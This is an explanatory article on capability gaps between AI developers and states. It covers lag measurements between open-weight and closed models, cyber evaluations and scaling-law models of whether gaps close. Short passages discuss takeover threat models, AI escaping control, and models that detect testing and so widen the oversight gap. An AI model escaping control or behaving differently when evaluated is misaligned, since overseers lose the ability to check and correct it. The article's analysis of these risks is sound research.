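# Gaps in AI Capability Between Actors: Misuse, Loss of Control and the Effect of Narrowing

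## What a capability gap is and why people disagree about its danger

A capability gap in artificial intelligence (AI) is the difference in capability between the best AI available to one actor and the best available to another. The actors may be companies, states or the public at large. The actor with the stronger AI is the leader, and the other is the follower. People often express the gap as a lag, meaning how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. If a company's newest model can do what its rival's model could do six months ago, the company lags its rival by six months.

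The size of a capability gap depends on how fast AI is improving as well as how many months the follower is behind. If an ability doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 70% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every month, the same follower has less than 2%.

Some researchers and officials fear that an actor with a wide enough lead could use it to dominate everyone else, or could lose control of a model that nobody else can match or check. Others expect leads to shrink before they become dangerous, because capabilities will spread and extra spending will bring smaller and smaller gains. Versions of both views were circulating by 2014, well before the current generation of AI systems.

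### The basic terms

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and its parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, whether or not it has been released. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets customers use the model through its own service. An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released.

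Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system that does what they ask, whether the person asking is a lone criminal or a head of government. Some writers use the word more broadly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also includes catastrophes that incautious people cause by accident.

Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such events from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who finds the term "poorly defined to date". On a loose reading, it includes a chatbot getting round one of its own safety rules. The study also reports a scale from the safety organisation Apollo Research. "Deviation" covers harm too small to affect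 a whole nation, "bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that people can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. People who worry about capability gaps are mostly concerned with the bounded and strict cases.

### Five gaps that are easy to confuse

The gap between companies is the most familiar, because anyone can compare their products. It is a poor guide to the gap between states, because a state's position depends on which companies it can call on and how much computing hardware it has to run their models. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, notes that only a few countries produce frontier models, although many groups are not far behind. It also proposes tracking "National Inference Compute", the sustained rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. Two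 states with the same model could differ greatly on this measure.

The gap between closed and open-weight models shows how far the general public, including criminals, is behind the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put this lag at less than a year. Developers cannot take back weights once they release them. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the resulting risks spread irreversibly across borders, and users can remove the models' safeguards fairly easily.

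The gap between a company's internal models and the ones the public can use is harder to see. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, developers now use AI internally to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work. One of the paper's priorities is a way for outside authorities to know about internal deployments that cross regulatory thresholds. Without one, outsiders who rank companies by their public models may get the order wrong.

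A fifth gap is between what a model can do and what the people overseeing it can check, rather than between actors. It widens if, for instance, the model can detect that it is being tested, or if the overseers rely on other AI systems whose trustworthiness nobody has verified.

These gaps can change independently. If a company trains a much stronger model and tells nobody, its lead over its rivals and the public grows, but public rankings don't change. If a rival then secretly trains an equal model, the gap between the two companies closes, but the public is as far behind as before. Meanwhile, the staff of both companies may understand less of what their models are doing than they did a year earlier. Whether "the gap is closing" is true therefore depends on which gap the speaker means.

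### How compute and algorithms produce capability

A developer trains a model by running data through a large network of parameters and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the model's errors. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and the total is the training compute. More compute allows a bigger network and more data, which in practice has meant a more capable model. Pruet and colleagues report that developers built the largest current models with more than ten billion times the compute of the largest models of 2010. Better algorithms get the same result from less arithmetic. The usual example is the transformer, a network design that is far more efficient to train in parallel on many chips. Researchers use the term effective compute for the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025)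 assumed that algorithms multiply effective compute by 2.8 a year and that cheaper hardware adds a factor of 1.4. At those rates, a developer with a constant budget gets nearly four times as much effective compute each year. Developers can also use compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers, so an actor's capability also depends on its budget for running models.

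A scaling law is a formula, which researchers fit to the results of many training runs, that relates such inputs to performance. The best known have the form

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀

where C is compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are constants that come from the data. With the value that Gundlach and colleagues used, α = 0.155, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the loss that remains above the floor. The law gives developers a reason to expect that a larger training run will produce a better model. It is less informative about what the model will then be able to do, since a given drop in loss has no fixed meaning in terms of useful or dangerous tasks.

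### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others if it chooses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), which asks whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. According to Katja Grace's summary for a reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom's answer is that a project will gain such an advantage if the gap between its capability and that of other projects is big enough. The project might not use the advantage, but if it did, and set up one authority able to solve every major problem of global coordination, the result would be what Bostrom calls a "singleton".

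The bar is high, and it is hard to find an agreed example of anyone meeting it. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader suggested the United States in 1945, when it had the world's only atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

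### The argument for danger

The case for treating a wide gap as dangerous has four premises.

1. A gap opens. One actor's best AI becomes much more capable than anyone else's.
2. The gap persists. Followers do not catch up before the leader has had time to act on its lead.
3. Capability converts into power. The stronger AI gives its owner economic, military or political strength that others cannot resist.
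4. Either the leader abuses that power, or its model escapes control and nobody else has anything strong enough to stop it.

Bostrom ties the opening of a gap to the speed of "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Leading projects in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. In a slow takeoff, a lead of that length is an ordinary head start. But if progress accelerates, a project that started only slightly later could still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

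In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) uses a small model to show how a capability gap could persist. Each project produces innovations at its own rate and either publishes them or keeps them private. Every project can use its own private innovations plus everything public. Suppose the leader makes ten innovations a year and keeps them private, while nine rivals make five each and publish them. After one year the leader can use 55 innovations and each rival 45; after two years, 110 and 90. The leader's advantage grows from 10 innovations to 20, even though the rivals together produce more than four times as many as the leader. Kokotajlo uses this to answer the common objection that one project could pull ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. This simple version of the model leaves out theft and leaks.

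Confident and cautious writers differ most in tone when they discuss how capability becomes power. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, states flatly that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Barnett and Scher also take the prospect seriously, but they list turning capability into power as a separate task, one a leading state could fail at. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. Katja Grace points out that a very capable AI may never act as one strategic unit, because its maker may have sold copies to customers with different aims.

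The last premise contains two alternatives, which depend on different facts. Abuse of power depends on people and institutions, specifically on who commands the leading project and who could refuse an order. Escape from control depends on the gap between the model and its overseers. It also requires less than domination. An AI system that wrecked much of civilisation and destroyed itself in the process would cause a catastrophe without ever having held a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

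People who accept most of these premises can still draw opposite conclusions from them. *Situational Awareness* uses them to argue that democracies should stay ahead of China. Barnett and Scher want the capacity for an international halt, and think a US government race for superintelligence carries a high risk of loss of control, war and authoritarian lock-in. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* challenges the "get there first" reasoning at an earlier step. It says the claim that AI could give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage needs its own analysis.

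### The counter-argument

Sceptics of this danger reason from a different starting point.

1. Capabilities diffuse. Followers buy, copy, steal or rediscover what the leader had first.
2. Returns diminish. Each further increase in spending buys the leader a smaller improvement.
3. The gap therefore stays small, or shrinks before it becomes dangerous.
4. So no actor gains a dominant position.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a guest contribution to Grace's post that new technologies normally spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition. He also argued that a small group with a technical edge will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined unless the edge is enormous. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and he thought such a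 jump conceivable but unlikely.

The premise about returns comes from Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They compare frontier models, whose developers spend exponentially more each year, with "meek" models trained on a fixed budget, and conclude from the scaling laws that the frontier models will eventually be only slightly more capable.

Sceptics also defend the final step by arguing that, even if a gap remains, rivals who are only slightly weaker can combine against the frontrunner. The standard precedent is the Industrial Revolution. In an essay published by the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo concedes that this precedent supports the sceptics, because although power became massively concentrated in a few leading nations, there were always several of them and they kept one another in check.

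### The premises that carry the weight

The argument that capability gaps are dangerous depends most on how long the gaps last. A gap opens whenever somebody builds a better model, but it does little harm of this kind if it closes before the leader can exploit it. How long it must last to be dangerous depends on how abruptly capability turns into advantage. Pruet and colleagues describe two limiting cases. If AI improves gradually as resources grow, a follower can safely wait. If it improves abruptly past some threshold, even a small lead could be decisive, and a rival who expects this has a motive to attack first.

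The counter-argument depends on diffusion, because with diminishing returns alone, a follower that stands still would keep falling behind, only more slowly. In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, the follower catches up because shared advances in hardware and algorithms let its fixed budget buy more every year. A sequel, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that leading companies may keep some of those advances to themselves, which could slow the followers substantially. It maintains that, as long as shared progress does not stop altogether, the gap still closes eventually on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap closes only if the measure rises extremely slowly as compute grows.

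A capability gap may also take a long time to close. Fogelson and colleagues find that even a gap that eventually closes will first widen. Gundlach and colleagues call the period when the gap is wide a "governance window", in which trusted organisations could learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. They warn that small groups could also use this period to accumulate power.

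## How large the gaps are today and how they are measured

On most public tests in 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by three to seven months. The range is wide partly because researchers test different skills and calculate the lag differently. A company's internal models are probably also a few months ahead of its public ones, but the evidence comes from a single company.

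### Computing a lag

A follower's lag is the number of days since a leader's model first scored at least as high as the follower's on the same test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag for open-weight models released since May 2024, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi's lag on release day was 64 days.

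After release day, the lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Nobody had done so by 3 December, when the lag was 93 days.

The leader's current score does not affect this calculation. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, but Kimi's lag would still have been 93 days if Fable 5.2 had scored 340 or 500. Measuring how much stronger the leader is also requires comparing the scores.

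Lags measured on release day understate a follower's average lag. Suppose a follower publishes a model every four months, and each one matches a leader's model that is two months old. The lag is two months on each release day, rises to six months just before the next release, and averages four. Raschka's release-day lags show no steady trend. In order of release, they include 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model.

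### General ability

The research group Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day of a period and averages the results, so its figure depends less on whether a new model has just come out. It scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed one. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

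The four-month average lag depends on a statistical choice. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, above GPT-5 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. A two-point difference is well within the index's uncertainty. Epoch therefore recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the reruns. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would be six months.

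### Length of task

A point on an index has no natural meaning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person would need to complete a task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds half the time.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trend lines to METR's data and arrives at a lag of about 4.4 months. The time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months on the same fit. In 4.4 months it therefore goes through 4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, and the ratio between the two horizons is

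2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

So the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model can. Mozilla puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which would give an open-weight model 4.4 months behind it a horizon of about seven. (Mozilla itself draws the line at eight hours.)

The ratio is sensitive to the assumed pace of progress. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in METR's data at ten times a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, the same 4.4-month lag would mean tasks 2.3 times as long. Mozilla also calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction", so the second decimal place in 1.74 isn't meaningful.

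### Hacking

Estimates for cybersecurity matter especially because stronger models can help attackers as well as defenders. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' cyber abilities since 2023. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI's first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier, puts the gap at 4 to 7 months. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

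The two ends of AISI's range come from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these, GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. In the second, the model has to break into a simulated computer network and work its way through it on its own. The network that AISI describes in most detail has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has fewer networks than short tasks and treats this result as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan.

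The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also assessed the same model and found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. Two government bodies, each using its own tests, therefore put the lag at about four months, at least for the skills that short tasks measure.

Three months later, Epoch estimated a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. Part of the difference may arise because AISI counted from one model's release to the other's, while Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, count the 6 to 7 months back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Counted from then, the lag would be four or five months, which is within AISI's range.

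When Z.ai announced the model, a headline in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described it as close to American AI. A model can fit that description and still be several months behind if the tests don't distinguish very well between it and American models.

AISI cautions against treating its result as a forecast. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen. The open-weight models in its July study matched closed models from before those jumps.

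### Companies and countries

Among the leading companies the gaps are shorter and the order changes often. In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the ECI, level with Claude Fable 5.1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google was at least seven weeks behind on the day Mantell and Stewart published those scores, because Fable 5.1 had come out on 1 September. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1 and scored 8 points higher, a difference as large as the average gap between open and closed models in the first half of the year.

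The open-weight figures also serve as rough estimates of the gap between the United States and China, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies and the strongest closed models from American ones. CAISI compared the two countries' models directly. It judged GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025. That is a lag of six months, two months longer than the lag in hacking. CAISI adds that GLM-5.2 was still significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Raschka put the Chinese lag at 93 days in early December.

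Among open-weight models alone, China is ahead. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index, against 337 for Kimi. That score put Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and about three months behind the leading Chinese model.

None of these figures includes the hardware needed to run the models, and the United States has far more of it than China. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

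### Inside and outside one company

The best evidence so far on the gap between internal and public models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their report includes a chart of public and internal models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

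Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used the chart to compare the best internal model with the best public one on each day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after accounting for a period when Anthropic had withdrawn its public model Fable.

A 5-point gap can be converted into time only roughly. On Epoch's index, an 8-point gap corresponded to a lag of four months under the lenient rule and six under the strict one. If AECI points represent about as much time, a 5-point gap is a lag of between two and a half and four months. The lower end looks more likely because METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and with faster growth each point represents less time. The gap would be wider if Brinton had counted from the day the first few employees got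 access.

This is a rough estimate for one company over seven months, and other developers may release their models sooner or later than Anthropic does. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Adding the estimate to the lag between open and closed models gives a rough measure of how far the public's open-weight models are behind what Anthropic's staff use. With Raschka's three months for December, the total is around six months.

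### Why the measurements disagree

| Source | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Open and closed models, general | 4 November 2026 (release day) | 64 days |
| Raschka | Open and closed models, general | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, general | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 under a stricter rule) |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of task | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
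| AISI | Open and closed models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (China) and American models | June 2026 (release day) | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Brinton | Anthropic's internal and public models | February to September 2026 | about 5 points |

Estimates of the gap vary partly because they measure different skills, and an average across skills can hide these differences. Mozilla's survey ranks the open-weight Kimi K3 first for building website interfaces, as judged by developers who don't know which model wrote what. On professional office work, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. By the usual formula, that means it wins about 63% of direct comparisons. The gap is larger for very long documents. In a test of finding several planted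 facts in a text of about a million tokens (word fragments), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Once all models score near a test's ceiling, the follower appears to have caught up even if a real difference remains. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that people design each benchmark to distinguish the models of the day, developers improve their scores until it no longer does, and then everyone moves on. In their account, the gap follows the same cycle. It opens when a leading company finds a new way to improve its models and closes as others work out how it was done. A single old test would therefore mainly show the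 gap closing.

METR's task lengths have no such ceiling in principle, but METR can only measure horizons as long as the tasks it has built allow. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that a horizon of 12 hours, the longest at the time, was already close to that limit. The estimates are therefore noisiest for the strongest models, and Mozilla's estimate of the lag depends on those models' scores.

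Developers also distort the measurements by tuning their models to well-known tests. According to Epoch, open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers have not seen, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones. Companies may also differ in how much they do this. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration drops from 1.9 to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR considers two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

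Epoch includes only models with enough public results, and Raschka counts only closed models that the public can use. Leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or business reasons, so both methods can date advances at the frontier too late and make the lag look shorter than it is.

Tuning and missing models both make the gap look too small, but a few other errors make it look too large. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also compared scores at equal numbers of tokens, although open-weight models are far cheaper to run. One long run on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with the cheaper models, so the scores may overstate how far behind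 that attacker is. On balance, the published lags for general ability are still more likely too short than too long, especially if the comparison is with the models the leading companies have rather than the ones they sell.

### A trend line that reached zero

In June 2026 Dborin, the founder of an AI company, published *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. It plotted the open-weight lag on the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points, when extended, reached zero on 3 December 2026.

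Dborin did not take the date very seriously, and repeated the exercise on 18 of the firm's benchmarks. The average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. Most of the shrinkage had come from coding, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other tests, the lag had grown moderately.

Raschka's count dates from the day the straight line was supposed to reach zero, and it shows a lag of 93 days. The straight line's prediction was therefore about three months too short, and the flat average was nearly two months too long, though both errors are approximate because Raschka used a different index. Raschka avoided the Intelligence Index because Artificial Analysis changes its tests from one version to the next, which is another reason to distrust a trend drawn through it. A lag of zero is also much harder to maintain than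 a lag of three months, because after catching up, the follower has to match the leader's next model on the day it comes out.

Similar trend lines are easy to draw from other data. In Mozilla's fit, the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open-weight models would close the current gap of 0.8 doublings in about eleven months and pull ahead in the second half of 2027. Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open-weight models take to catch up with the first closed model of an era has halved with each new era, but this trend rests on only three eras.

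## How diminishing returns to compute could close a gap

Some researchers predict capability gaps by working out how spending turns into performance, instead of extending past trends. In the simplest version, capabilities spread to everyone but the leader stays ahead. If returns to compute diminish steeply enough, the leader's advantage also shrinks. How steeply they must diminish depends on how capability is measured, and the same two AI models can converge on one measure while diverging on another.

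### Cheaper training helps the leader too

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper every year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of programs that label photographs. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train one to 93% accuracy on a standard test set. By 2021 it cost $5, an average fall of nearly three-quarters a year.

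Pilz and colleagues split the consequences into an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance because it costs less. The performance effect is that everyone's best model improves, including the leader's, because a given budget buys more performance.

They illustrate this with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, who each spend a constant amount. Some capability, X, appears once a model's performance passes a threshold. At first nobody can afford it. After one round of efficiency gains the large investor has X, after two the company has it, and after three the individual does. The large investor has stayed ahead the whole time and by then has a much better model, perhaps with a new capability that nobody else can reach. Evidence that capabilities are spreading is therefore not evidence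 that the gap is closing.

The leader loses its advantage only if its own improvement slows. Pilz and colleagues suggest that this happens when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved accuracy since. Usefulness can also reach a ceiling while performance keeps improving. For example, a voice-controlled device that only needs to recognise a fixed list of commands does not become more useful when it gets better at rare words. Pilz and colleagues add that quickly diminishing returns could have a similar effect without a ceiling, but they do not calculate how quickly returns would have to diminish.

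### A model in which the gap closes

Gundlach and colleagues did that calculation in 2025, using loss as the measure of performance. If a model is given the words "I really like" and the actual next word is "chocolate", its loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate" (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The model's overall loss is the average of these values over a long text.

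In their model, a leader and a follower start with the same budget, which buys C₀ operations of compute. Every year hardware delivers g_h times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth g_a times as much. Both actors benefit from both kinds of progress. The follower's budget stays constant, while the leader multiplies its budget by g_i every year. After t years their effective compute is

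follower: C₀ · (g_h · g_a)^t

leader: C₀ · (g_h · g_a · g_i)^t

The scaling law L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L₀ turns each of these into a loss. Subtracting the leader's loss from the follower's cancels the floor L₀ and leaves

ΔL(t) = A·[C₀(g_h · g_a)^t]^(−α) − A·[C₀(g_h · g_a · g_i)^t]^(−α)

Gundlach and colleagues set g_h = 1.4, g_a = 2.8, g_i = 3.57, α = 0.155 and A = 1,070. The starting budget is $1,000, which buys about 10^20 operations. With these numbers both actors start 0.85 above the floor. The follower's effective compute grows 3.92 times a year and the leader's 14 times, so the follower's distance from the floor shrinks by 19% a year and the leader's by 34%:

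ΔL(t) ≈ 0.85 · (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

The gap widens at first, because the leader is improving faster. But the leader is soon taking 34% off a small remainder, while the follower is taking 19% off a much larger one. The gap is at its widest when the two losses are falling by the same amount per year. Setting the derivative of ΔL to zero gives the date:

t* = ln[ ln(g_h · g_a · g_i) / ln(g_h · g_a) ] / (α · ln g_i)

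= ln(2.639 / 1.366) / (0.155 × 1.273) ≈ 3.3 years

The gap at that point is about 0.20, and it falls to 0.09 by year 10 and 0.01 by year 20. In year 10 the leader spends roughly 340,000 times as much as the follower, but its advantage is less than half what it was in year 3.

By then the leader is only 0.014 above the floor and the follower is 0.102 above it, so nearly all of the remaining gap is the follower's distance from the floor. Without shared progress, the follower would stay 0.85 above the floor, and the gap would grow towards 0.85.

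Because the leader is so close to the floor, its exact spending has little effect in the later years. The model's spending projection becomes unrealistic by then, reaching about $114 trillion for a single training run in year 20, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. Gundlach and colleagues also tried versions in which the leader's spending slows or stops growing after five years, and the loss gap changed little.

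### Other numbers give a different timetable

The table shows how the gap changes under other assumptions. In every row, both actors start 0.85 above the floor and the leader's spending grows by a factor of 3.57 each year.

| Exponent α | Algorithmic progress per year | Widest after | Widest gap | Gap in year 10 | Gap in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.155 | 2.8 times, shared | 3.3 years | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
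| 0.057 | 2.8 times, shared | 9.1 years | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.155 | 6 times, shared | 2.4 years | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.155 | 1.9 times, shared | 4.3 years | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.155 | 2.8 times for the leader, none for the follower | 5.8 years | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The exponent of 0.057 comes from an older scaling law, from 2020. With a smaller exponent, loss falls more slowly as compute grows. Here that makes the whole timetable 2.7 times as long without changing the height of the peak, so the gap would take about 54 years to fall to 0.01. This is probably too pessimistic, because researchers found a mistake in the 2020 approach and corrected it in 2022, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* recounts.

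Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute developers need to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If followers share in all of that progress, the gap peaks earlier and at a lower level, and is almost gone after ten years.

The figure of 1.9 is a rough estimate from experiments on small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations of compute, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. It covers only the first stage of training, but the experiment used about a tenth of the follower's starting compute in Gundlach and colleagues' model, so the estimate may be closer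 to what a small developer gets from public research.

In the last row, the follower benefits from cheaper chips but from none of the new algorithms. The gap still closes eventually, but it peaks at more than twice the height of the original model's gap and is still above that original peak after 20 years.

### What a difference in loss is worth

A loss gap of 0.20 means that, on a typical word, the leader's model gives the correct word about 22% more probability than the follower's does. A gap of 0.09 means about 9% more, and a gap of 0.01 means about 1% more.

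Gundlach and colleagues also express the gap as the amount of text an ideal observer would need to work out which model predicts it better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. This is about 2.65/ΔL tokens. The observer needs 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 in year 10 and 220 in year 20, so the models become harder to tell apart, but a long paragraph is still enough.

It is much less clear what these differences mean for the tasks people care about. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that loss is key to understanding progress in AI, and published OpenAI's own measurements. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a system with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI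 measured these losses on a set of computer code, so they are not directly comparable with the model's predicted losses. Still, if a difference of 0.08 separates GPT-3.5 from GPT-4, a gap of 0.09 after ten years isn't obviously small.

Gundlach and colleagues give one reason why models with a small difference in loss can differ greatly in ability. Only a few of the words in a large body of text depend on arithmetic. A model that learns to add will predict those words much better, but its average loss over all the text will barely fall.

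They therefore repeated the exercise with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by fitting an S-shaped curve relating loss to score. The gap in scores also starts small, widens and then closes. If a task requires several correct answers in a row, the leader keeps its advantage for longer.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

In 2026 all three joined two colleagues in correcting the argument. Fogelson and colleagues asked which measures of capability behave like loss. They call a measure "meek" if the gap on it eventually falls to zero, even though the leader's compute keeps growing exponentially faster than the follower's. They call it "mighty" if the gap never disappears, whether it keeps growing or settles at a constant size.

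The paper's first result is that every bounded measure is meek, meaning that the follower eventually catches up with the leader. If a test score cannot exceed 100%, both developers' scores rise towards the same limit. The leader gets close to it first and then has little room left to improve, so the follower catches up. This holds as long as the follower's effective compute keeps growing and more compute never lowers the score.

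The second result is about measures without a ceiling. These are meek only if they grow more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. (The proof also assumes that the measure grows in a regular way, without endlessly speeding up and slowing down.)

To see where this threshold comes from, take a measure that rises by one point every time compute grows tenfold. Its returns diminish severely, because each point takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Yet in Gundlach and colleagues' model, the leader would gain 1.15 points a year and the follower 0.59, so the gap would grow by 0.56 points every year indefinitely.

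Taking the logarithm of compute a second time gives a measure, log log C, that grows much more slowly. It rises by about 0.69 each time compute is squared, and by only 0.26 when compute goes from 10^20 to 10^26 operations. On this measure, the leader's advantage levels off at about 0.66. The gap closes only on measures that grow even more slowly than log log C.

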